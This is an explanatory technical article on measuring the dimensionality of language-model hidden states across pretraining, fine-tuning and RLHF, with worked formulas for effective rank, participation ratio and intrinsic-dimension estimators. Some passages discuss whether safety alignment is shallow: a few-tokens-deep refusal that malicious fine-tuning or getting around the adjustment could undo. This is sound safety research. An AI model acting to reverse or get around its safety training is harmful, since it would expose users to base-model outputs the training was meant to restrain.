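# What the dimensionality of representations shows about fine-tuning and RLHF

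## Training stages, hidden states and what "shallow" means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Inside the network, each piece of text becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors from many texts form a cloud in a space with one axis per number. The dimensionality of the model's representations is roughly the number of directions in which that cloud spreads. It can be much lower than the number of axes, just as a sheet of paper is nearly flat even though it lies in three-dimensional space.

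The spread changes as a model trains. Developers first train a model on a large amount of general text. They then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of data, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of response that people prefer. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the spread through both phases using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Such measurements are relevant to an older dispute about whether alignment training, the part meant to make a model helpful and keep it from assisting with harm, changes a model deeply or only superficially.

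### From tokens to probabilities

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model looks up a starting vector for each one. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other positions into each vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector. The resulting vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A 40-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 1,280 hidden states.

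*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that attention in these models lets the hidden state at each position draw on every earlier position but no later one. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and its state at the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. This is the main reason Li and colleagues chose to measure that vector.

The step from hidden state to probabilities is short. The model holds one output vector w_v for each token v in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final hidden state h with each of these to get a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

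p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

To write a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different first word can change the whole answer.

The vocabulary usually has many times more entries than h has numbers, so all the probabilities are computed from a comparatively small vector. The formula also shows that the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its effect. A large change to h leaves the probabilities unchanged if it raises every score by the same amount, while a small change in the direction that separates "Sure" from "Sorry" may switch the response from one to the other.

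### What each stage trains on

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to make each actual next token in the training text more probable. Formally, it minimises the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the tokens of that text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full run by the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining on more selective data, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions. The Olmo 3 midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so a comparison of the model before and after post-training starts from one that has already trained on some assistant-like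 text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on example responses. When these answer instructions, the stage is also called instruction tuning. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes two practical differences from pretraining. Developers normally apply the loss only to the response, so the model does not train to predict what users type, and they use a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower. They also wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens marking whose turn it is. The amount of data varies widely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples at this stage, while the open recipe in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used about 940,000 prompts.

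SFT supplies a response to imitate. Preference training supplies a judgement about which of two responses is better, and in classical RLHF this takes two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people chose. Then the language model writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left unchecked, this optimisation will find text that scores well and reads as nonsense, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. So the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, typically the SFT checkpoint:

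maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and β sets how much the drift costs.

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two agree exactly. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q measures how much more probable P makes an outcome than Q does, on a log scale, averaged over outcomes drawn from P. If the reference model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 each as opening words, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With the two models swapped, it is about 0.51, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although people in the field often call it one. The divergence over a whole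 response is the sum of the average divergences at its successive tokens, so researchers studying depth can use it to see where in a response two models differ.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters for the training stages. Lambert sets out a derivation in which SFT minimises KL(data ‖ model), which penalises the model for giving low probability to anything in the training data. RLHF with the penalty above minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the reference model reweighted towards high reward. This penalises the model for producing responses that the target would not, but the model can neglect some good responses with fairly little penalty.

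That reweighted target has an exact formula, π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits it. Solve the formula for r, and the reward becomes β times the log of how much more probable the trained model makes a response than the reference did, plus a term in Z(x) that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. No separate reward model is needed. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, DPO minimises

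−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents this as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. There is still a pull towards the reference model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it is now implicit in the ratios. One practical difference remains: standard DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, while RLHF keeps sampling fresh responses from the model as it changes.

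Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) again trains on fresh samples from the model, but it replaces the reward model with a check. A response gets a fixed reward if its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and nothing otherwise. In Tülu 3, RLVR came last, after SFT and DPO, and used roughly 10,000 prompts.

Most openly documented models went through pretraining, SFT, preference training and RLVR in that order, but other orders are possible. Ettinger and colleagues also released a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, that goes straight from the base model to RLVR. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. So an effect observed at the DPO stage is an effect of DPO on a model with a particular training history.

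### Why anyone asks about depth

Lambert compares the base model Llama 3.1 405B with Tülu 3 405B, which started from the same base weights. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base model completes it correctly, then continues with stray web-page text about executive orders and plant-breeding treaties. Tülu names George W. Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. The two behave very differently, but the base model already contained the fact, and quite possibly most of Tülu's internals too. This is a concern for safety because, if good conduct is a thin adjustment to a base model, anyone who gets around the adjustment may still have access to whatever the base model could produce.

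The best-known statement of the thin-adjustment view is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023). It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Lambert partly agrees, and Lambert's textbook describes an "elicitation view" in which post-training mostly draws out potential the base model already has. But Lambert thinks "superficial" is the wrong word for training that can produce long chains of reasoning, and expects even the elicitation view to fit light recipes better than the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models. DeepSeek's R1, which made RLVR famous, took about 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and post-training's share of compute has been growing.

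Part of the trouble is that the hypothesis's terms were never defined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that its supporters have argued from three different facts: a model can adapt to a new task from few examples, with few changed parameters, or with only a good prompt. They propose a common measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that the program is short for many hard tasks. This resolves at least one disagreement, because critics had taken the hypothesis to mean that performance should plateau after very little training, whereas the new definition only requires that a short program can reach some good level. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold for how short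 counts as superficial. Their definition also concerns performance on tasks and doesn't directly address whether safety training holds.

### Four things "shallow" can mean

For alignment training, at least four claims travel under the one word.

- Few tokens: only the start of the response changes. A harmful request now gets "I cannot" as its opening, but given any other opening the model continues much as it did before.
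- Small weight change: the weights barely move. Each one ends up within a fraction of a per cent of its earlier value.
- Few directions: the change is confined to a handful of directions. Training has the effect of adding one fixed vector to the hidden states at some layer.
- Easily reversed: a little further training undoes it. A few steps on a hundred contrary examples bring the old behaviour back.

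Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use "shallow safety alignment" in the few-tokens sense. They argue that current safety training is shallow in this sense and therefore fragile. The link between few tokens and easy reversal is an empirical claim that does not follow from the definitions, since simple cases show that the four senses of "shallow" can occur separately.

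The weight update ΔW is the weight matrix after a training stage minus the matrix before it. The size of ΔW doesn't determine how many directions it acts along. If ΔW is a tiny multiple of the identity matrix, it can be arbitrarily small and still affect every direction equally. If ΔW is the product of a column vector and a row vector, it acts along only one direction but can be very large.

The number of tokens that change is also separate from the extent of the internal changes. A model that switches from answering in English to answering in French differs at nearly every token of every response, yet adding one direction to its hidden states might in principle be enough to cause the switch. Another model might change only its opening word, "Sorry" or "Sure", and still need extensive internal changes to tell which word each request should get.

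The size of a change does not determine how easily it can be reversed. If a tiny edit scrambles the few weights on which a stored telephone number depends, no amount of training on other text will bring the digits back. A large change can be easy to undo if the behaviour it produced depends on one small part of the network. Any definition of "easily" must also specify the resources allowed, since someone who has kept the old checkpoint can reverse any training at once by loading it.

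Some authors instead use "depth" to mean where in the stack of layers a change occurs. Laubrock separates what a model represents from readout, which is how the model turns that representation into an answer. A change in readout can begin in early layers, because attention there already determines which information later positions pick up.

The senses of "shallow" are easy to confuse because the literature discusses them together. The related-work section of *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, covers changes concentrated in early tokens, low-dimensional safety directions and vulnerability to malicious fine-tuning within a few paragraphs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, however, argues that finding localised components for refusal supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a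 filter added at the end.

### Three objects with a dimension

"Low-dimensional" has a similar problem, since it can describe at least three different things.

One object whose dimension can be measured is the cloud of hidden states. A researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs the model over a few thousand texts and stacks the resulting vectors. The cloud's dimension depends on both the model and the texts, so if the same model is run only on arithmetic problems, the cloud will have a different shape.

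A weight matrix also has a dimension, which can be measured without any texts. This dimension describes how many independent directions the matrix can pass on with appreciable strength.

The third is the weight update ΔW, the difference between the weights of two checkpoints. It can have a low dimension even if both weight matrices have a high one. The fine-tuning method LoRA (low-rank adaptation) permits only updates with few directions, so a low-dimensional ΔW from a LoRA run doesn't show whether unrestricted training would have stayed within so few directions.

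People often infer one of these from another, typically concluding from "the update has few directions" that "the representations hardly changed" or "the representations became simpler". A single layer that computes h = Wx shows why these inferences fail. Suppose 90% of the variation in the cloud of h lies along one direction and the rest is spread evenly over a hundred others. An update with one direction can cancel the dominant one, which changes the cloud from nearly one-dimensional to evenly spread over a hundred directions. Now suppose training rotates every hidden state through the same angle in every plane. If W has full rank, so does the update ΔW, but the cloud keeps the same dimension.

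## How dimensionality is measured

Most measures of dimensionality start from one large matrix, F, whose rows are the last-token hidden states of M texts at one layer. It has d columns, where d is the length of a hidden state (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). Li and colleagues used 15,000 passages from FineWeb, a dataset of English web text, each up to 512 tokens long. A researcher first centres the cloud by subtracting the average row from every row, and then computes the covariance matrix

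Σ = (1/M) FᵀF

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Looking at coordinates one at a time can be misleading. For example, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) differ in both coordinates but lie on a single line.

Eigenvectors solve this problem. A direction v is an eigenvector of Σ if Σv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the cloud along v. For the two points above, the eigenvalues are 2 along the diagonal and 0 perpendicular to it. A d × d covariance matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, are the cloud's spectrum.

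The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same spectrum without forming Σ. It factors F as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. The columns of V are the eigenvectors of Σ, and λ_i = s_i²/M. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the two methods as equivalent. The SVD also works for any matrix, including a weight matrix or a weight update. For these matrices, each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along one direction.

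### Turning a spectrum into one number

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. This is of little use for real hidden states, because noise or rounding error gives nearly every direction some variance. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a version that can take fractional values. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get its share of the variance, p_i. Then

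effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i )

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the shares are more even. If n directions have equal variance, the formula gives exactly n. For an uneven cloud, it gives what Del Giudice (2020) calls an equivalent number of dimensions, which is the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would produce the same entropy.

The participation ratio uses squares instead of logarithms:

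participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i² = 1 / Σ p_i²

Stable rank compares the total with the largest term alone. Researchers mostly use it for weight matrices:

stable rank = Σ s_i² / s₁²

If one direction holds 70% of the variance and three others hold 10% each, the entropy is 0.94, so the effective rank is about 2.56. The squared shares add up to 0.52, which gives a participation ratio of about 1.92, and the stable rank is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the other 30% were instead spread evenly over 300 directions, the effective rank would rise to about 10.2, while the participation ratio would rise only to about 2.04 and the stable rank would not change.

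| Measure | 70% in one direction, 10% in each of 3 | 70% in one direction, 0.1% in each of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 301 |
| Effective rank | 2.56 | 10.2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| Stable rank | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The effective rank quadruples while the participation ratio barely changes, because the participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, which makes small shares negligible. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a researcher finds that a model's representations "expanded" during training.

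The result can even depend on which version of effective rank is used. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, take the entropy of the normalised singular values. Li and colleagues also use the name RankMe, but they normalise the covariance eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Weak directions count for much more in the singular-value version, which would give the two clouds in the table scores of about 3.58 and 250. RankMe values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula. Even then, Garrido and colleagues, whose experiments covered 110 image models, advise using the number only to compare runs of the same training method.

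The spectral decay exponent, which papers call αReQ, describes the shape of the spectrum. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, found that the eigenvalues of image models often follow a power law,

λ_i ∝ i^(−α)

A power-law spectrum appears as a straight line with slope −α on a plot of log λ_i against log i, so fitting a line gives the exponent. The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when α = 1 and a hundredth when α = 2. For a spectrum of 1,000 directions, raising α from 1 to 2 cuts the effective rank from about 180 to about 5.

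Effective rank can never exceed d, so a wider model may score higher just because it has more dimensions. The exponent α has no such ceiling, but using it assumes that the spectrum follows a power law. Garrido and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when representations collapse onto a few directions.

All these formulas weight a direction by its variance, which isn't the same as its importance to the model. Li and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on SciQ, a science test with four answers per question. The model normally scored 83.8%. It scored 22.5%, roughly chance, when they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, and 84.9% when they removed only those ten. They take this as a reason to prefer measures that use the full spectrum over those that use only the top few directions. That seems right, but effective rank still gives a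 low-variance direction very little weight, however much the model depends on it.

### Curved clouds

A spectrum measures variance along straight directions, so it can overstate the dimension of a curved cloud. For example, take a helix with points (cos t, sin t, ct), 20 turns, a radius of 1 and a height of about 2.45. Its variance is close to 0.5 in all three directions, so its effective rank is almost exactly 3. But its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, is 1, because t alone is enough to locate any point on the curve.

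Most studies of language models estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, because no matrix calculation gives it directly. They use the fact that the volume within a radius r grows as r^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension, not the length of the hidden state. Doubling the volume requires doubling the radius on a line, but increasing it by only 7% in ten dimensions. So in a high-dimensional cloud, a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly any further away than its nearest.

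Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into an estimator called TwoNN. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. The ball that reaches the first neighbour has volume ωr₁^d, where ω depends only on d. The shell between the two neighbours has volume ω(r₂^d − r₁^d). If the points fall at random with constant density in this small region, the two volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, much like the waiting times between random arrivals. For two such quantities, the probability that the shell is more than t times the ball is 1/(1 + t). The ratio of shell to ball is μ^d − 1, so

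P(μ > m) = 1 / (1 + m^d − 1) = m^(−d)

This is a Pareto law with exponent d. It does not depend on the density of the points, which is the method's main advantage, since nobody knows the density of hidden states.

The mean of ln μ is therefore 1/d, so if ln μ averages 0.1 over all the points, the estimated dimension is about 10. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives the estimate as (n − 1)/Σ ln μ_i for n points, where the −1 removes a small bias. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shortcut, ln 2 divided by the log of the median μ, which gives the same answer when the Pareto law holds.

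Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of the ratios and fit a straight line to the distribution of the rest. For 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they estimated a dimension of 2.01 with or without the discarded ratios. For a cloud with many extreme outliers and a true dimension of 20, discarding the largest ratios changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

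Random error is fairly small if the assumptions hold. For a dimension d estimated from n texts, it is roughly d/√n, or about 0.14 when d is 10 and n is 5,000. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, used 5,000 examples per dataset to get stable estimates. They also distinguish the dimension of representations from parameter-space intrinsic dimension, which concerns how many weights fine-tuning needs to adjust.

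### Larger neighbourhoods

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, uses k neighbours instead of two. With T_j(x) as the distance from a point x to its j-th neighbour, Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it as

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} ln( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^(−1)

With k = 2, the formula reduces to 1/ln μ for a single point. A larger k reduces random error by using more distances, but it requires the density to be constant over a larger region. The formula gives a separate estimate for each point, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) lists two ways to combine them: the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean, which averages the inverses and then inverts the result. For estimates of 5 and 20, the arithmetic mean is 12.5 and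 the harmonic mean is 8. Denti and colleagues' derivation leads to the harmonic mean, which for k = 2 is the same as TwoNN apart from the small bias correction.

A neighbourhood can also be too small. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions and added a little random noise. A single number fixes each point's position on the spiral, so the spiral's dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99. The nearest neighbours were so close together that the distances between them came mostly from the noise, which spreads in all three directions.

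The helix shows the opposite problem. With 10,000 random points on it, a point's nearest neighbours lie on the same turn, and TwoNN should estimate a dimension of about 1. With only 100 points, the nearest neighbours mostly lie on other turns, so the curve looks more like the surface of a cylinder and the estimate rises towards 2. The correct dimension may therefore depend on the choice of scale.

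GRIDE, the estimator that Denti and colleagues proposed, makes the scale adjustable. It compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th. Under the same assumptions as before, the ratio μ has the density

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / ( B(k, k) · μ^((2k−1)d + 1) )

where B is the beta function, here just a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting k = 1 gives dμ^(−d−1), the Pareto density behind TwoNN. For larger k there is no formula for the best estimate, so a computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. In exchange, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) illustrates, the distributions for different dimensions overlap less as k grows, which makes them easier to tell apart.

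Researchers usually repeat the estimate for several values of k and look for a range over which it stays level. Facco and colleagues had earlier done something similar by thinning out the data. For a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, they found a plateau at 2 with about 1,000 points, but the noise affected estimates from larger samples. Schulte and Rügamer applied GRIDE to language models at six scales, comparing distances to the first and second neighbours at the smallest scale and to the 32nd and 64th at the largest. However, they argue that none of these estimators tracks the true dimension of a network's layers.

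### Low intrinsic dimension with high effective rank

In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) use the helix to distinguish intrinsic dimension from effective rank, and ask which better predicts representation quality. They avoid TwoNN because it fails badly on regularly spaced data. If points sit at equal intervals along a curve, each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The ratio of those distances, μ, is then close to 1, so ln μ is close to zero and the estimated dimension tends to infinity.

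The IdEst method builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. In d dimensions, the tree's length grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d), where n is the number of points. Adding points along a curve hardly lengthens the tree, while on a surface, quadrupling the number of points roughly doubles its length. If m is the slope of log length against log n, the dimension is 1/(1 − m).

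They compared 33 pretrained image models, testing the quality of each with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's representations while the model itself stays fixed. On ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.74. Models with higher effective rank (in the singular-value version) also tended to score higher, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.49. During the training of one model, DINO, intrinsic dimension fell while effective rank rose.

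In Mordacq and colleagues' explanation, a good representation compresses the inputs onto a surface with few degrees of freedom and bends that surface through many directions, so that different inputs don't end up with nearly the same vector. The gap between the two numbers would then reflect curvature. They also cite a theoretical bound in which error falls with the number of labelled examples N as N^(−1/d). With a million examples, that factor is about 0.25 for d = 10 and 0.5 for d = 20.

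The comparison is somewhat unfair to effective rank, as Mordacq and colleagues acknowledge, because the 33 models have different widths and a model's effective rank can't exceed its width. When they used the measures to choose among training settings for a single method, the results were mixed. For VICReg, choosing by effective rank gave the best model available, at 69.1% accuracy, while choosing by IdEst gave one at 65.5%. For I-JEPA, choosing by IdEst gave a model at 66.4%, just short of the best, while choosing by effective rank gave one at 61.9%. These are all image models, so the results are weak evidence about language models. They do show that the two kinds of dimension can move in opposite directions during training, so when Li and colleagues report a rise in effective rank, the intrinsic dimension may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

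### Changes that leave every number the same

As in the earlier example of a single layer, rotating the whole cloud of hidden states doesn't change its dimension. If a rotation matrix Q turns every hidden state h into Qh, the covariance matrix Σ becomes QΣQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so effective rank, participation ratio, stable rank and α don't change. Distances between points don't change either, so neither do TwoNN, MLE, GRIDE or IdEst. But the representations have changed, and the model's output can change completely as a result. If the output vectors for "Sure" and "Sorry" stay where they were, a quarter turn can move a hidden state from the direction of one to the direction of the other.

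Like rotation, adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the measured dimensionality unchanged, because the distances between states stay the same and centring removes the vector from the covariance. Yet adding a fixed vector is one of the simplest ways training might make a model refuse more often. The measures also ignore which hidden state belongs to which text. If a model swapped the hidden states of its harmful and harmless prompts, it would refuse the wrong requests, but the measured dimensionality would be the same.

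The measured dimensionality can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Doubling one coordinate of every final hidden state and halving the matching entry in every output vector changes the spectrum of the hidden states but leaves every next-token probability the same.

### Choices that alter a reading

The same checkpoint can give very different dimension estimates depending on which layer the vectors come from and where in that layer they are collected. Joshi and colleagues measured 28 language models and found that the intrinsic dimension of the feed-forward outputs rises to a clear peak in the middle layers and then falls. The trend was more gradual in the hidden states, to which the layers add those outputs. Janapati and Ji estimate the dimension at every layer and average the estimates, which gives one figure per model but can hide a rise in some layers and a fall in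 others.

The effects of token position and text are hard to separate. In a web passage cut off at 512 tokens, the last token may be any word in the middle of a sentence, and almost anything could follow. In Joshi and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts, the last token comes just before the model answers A or B. Representations of that token would probably form a narrower cloud than those from web passages and cluster by answer, even in the same model at the same layer.

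Centring can matter more than any of these. Suppose a cloud of vectors spreads evenly over 100 directions, but the squared length of its average vector is nine times its total variance. Its effective rank is 100 with centring but only about 2.2 without it, because the direction of the average vector then dominates. Li and colleagues assume centred vectors, while the formula in Garrido and colleagues' paper has no centring step.

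After centring, M texts can span at most M − 1 directions, and small samples lower the measured dimensionality well before that limit is reached. For a random cloud spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the participation ratio would come out near 800 with 1,000 texts and near 3,200 with 15,000. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, propose a corrected estimator, and its results on a language model's hidden states did not vary with the sample size. Noise, in contrast, raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's vector over a limited number of contexts, and notes that the remaining noise has this effect because it spreads evenly over all directions. Li and colleagues did not use a corrected estimator, but they repeated their pretraining measurements with different numbers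 of texts, text lengths and datasets, and found the same pattern of rises and falls each time.

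## How dimensionality changes during pretraining

A language model's loss falls almost continuously during pretraining, but Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of its last-token hidden states drops quickly at the start, then grows two- to threefold, then shrinks. They found this pattern in two families of open models: OLMo-2, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI trained at many sizes on a smaller dataset. The spectral decay exponent moved in the opposite direction, as expected when variance spreads out and then concentrates.

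The pattern appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in intermediate layers as well as the last one. All the Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, so their agreement is weaker replication than the number of models suggests, and OLMo-2 is a more independent check. Li and colleagues also had only one training run per model, so their error bars cover the choice of texts but not variation between training runs.

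The initial collapse is short and coincides with warm-up, when developers raise the learning rate from near zero to its full value. The collapse may not be specific to language. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a randomly initialised model trained on time series. Its hidden states began almost evenly spread over all directions, and their effective rank then collapsed in nearly every layer.

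At this stage, a language model can barely write. Li and colleagues prompted OLMo-2 7B with a sentence about an old map on a wooden table at two points in training. After 1,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, the model wrote that the table was "a large, large, and large" and kept repeating the phrase. After 920,000 steps, it described a map of the area around a town, covered in notes and coloured markers. A model needs only a few directions to predict much the same common words after every text, which fits the low effective rank early in training.

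### What the models learned in each phase

Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with an ∞-gram model, which contains no neural network, to find out whether the expansion was related to memorising the training data. The ∞-gram model predicts the next token by finding the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counting which tokens follow it there. If the stretch occurs 100 times and "Paris" follows it 90 times, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9.

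They then took general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and calculated the probability that each of the two models gave to the answer. Their memorisation score is the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities, so it is high when the language model gives its highest probabilities to the same answers as the simple counts do. A high score therefore doesn't mean the model can recite passages from its training data. The score also mostly reflects short phrases, since the matching stretch was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases and more than eight in only 1.3%.

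In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the memorisation score rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on the SciQ science test improved during both the expansion and the contraction. TriviaQA accuracy rose suddenly at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, so most of the gain came during the contraction.

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during the expansion and long-range dependencies during the contraction. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. Trivia questions are usually short and often require rare facts, so the late gain could come from learning those facts rather than from using longer context. The scoring may also make the rise look more sudden than it was. On a four-option test like SciQ, partial knowledge helps a model rule out wrong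 options, while on TriviaQA it doesn't raise the score until the model produces the right answer.

Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at about −0.6 to −0.9. But accuracy also rose during the expansion, so the negative correlation must come from the contraction and the initial collapse. The very small p-values that Li and colleagues report are also hard to interpret, because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations. They call their findings "primarily correlational". A stronger test would be to prevent the contraction in a language model and see whether the TriviaQA gain still occurred.

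### A toy model of the phases

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues built a model small enough to analyse. A matrix θ turns each input x into a vector of d features, h = θx. Each class i, which stands for a token in the vocabulary, has an output vector w_i. A softmax turns the scores w_i · h into probabilities p(i), as in the last step of a language model. As in language models, some classes have many more training examples than others, and there are fewer features than classes. The inputs are perpendicular to each other, so changing θ to fit one example doesn't change the features of another.

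Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the features of an example from class c, and the output vector of class i, by

Δh = η ( w_c − Σ_j p(j) w_j )

Δw_i = η Σ ( y_i − p(i) ) h

Here η is the learning rate, y_i is 1 if an example belongs to class i and 0 otherwise, and the sum in the second line runs over all examples. The features of each example move towards the output vector of the correct class and away from the average of all output vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. Each output vector moves towards the features of examples in its own class and away from those of examples in other classes.

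Frequent classes separate first because every example of a class adds to the gradient on that class's output vector, so a class with 100 examples gets 100 contributions at each step, while a class with two gets only two. The gap then compounds, because a longer output vector produces larger updates to the features of its own examples, and longer features produce larger updates to the output vector.

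A second result concerns the directions that training uses. Let the rows of H be the feature vectors of all the examples, and the columns of W the output vectors. Let A be the matrix of prediction errors, the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. In continuous time, the updates become

dH/dt = −ηAWᵀ and dW/dt = −ηHᵀA

It follows that HᵀH and WWᵀ change at exactly the same rate. If they are equal at the start, they stay equal, and the features and output vectors share the same directions and the same singular values. Li and colleagues then show that each singular value s_i grows at the rate

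ds_i/dt = η g_i s_i

where g_i = −u_iᵀAv_i measures how much of the remaining error training can correct along direction i, with u_i and v_i the matching singular vectors of H and W. For the same g, a direction with a singular value of 2 grows twice as fast as one with a singular value of 1. This is why later information tends to pile onto directions that are already dominant.

But proportional growth alone doesn't cause a contraction. If singular values of 2 and 1 double to 4 and 2, the two directions still hold 80% and 20% of the variance, and the effective rank stays at about 1.65. The effective rank falls only if g is larger for the dominant direction, so that its share of the variance grows. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the evidence for it comes from a simulation.

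In the simulation, the features and output vectors of the frequent classes separated first and aligned with each other. Both sets of vectors then spread out, which made the predictions for frequent classes more confident and raised the effective rank. The rare classes separated last. Because there were fewer features than classes, they had no unused direction left, so training reused the existing ones. After about 200 steps, the largest eigenvalue began to grow faster than the second, and the effective rank fell.

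Li and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time:

- With two examples in every class, the effective rank kept rising and never contracted.
- With three features for four classes, it also kept rising. Four points can sit at equal distances from each other in three dimensions, at the corners of a tetrahedron, so the rare classes don't have to crowd into directions already in use.
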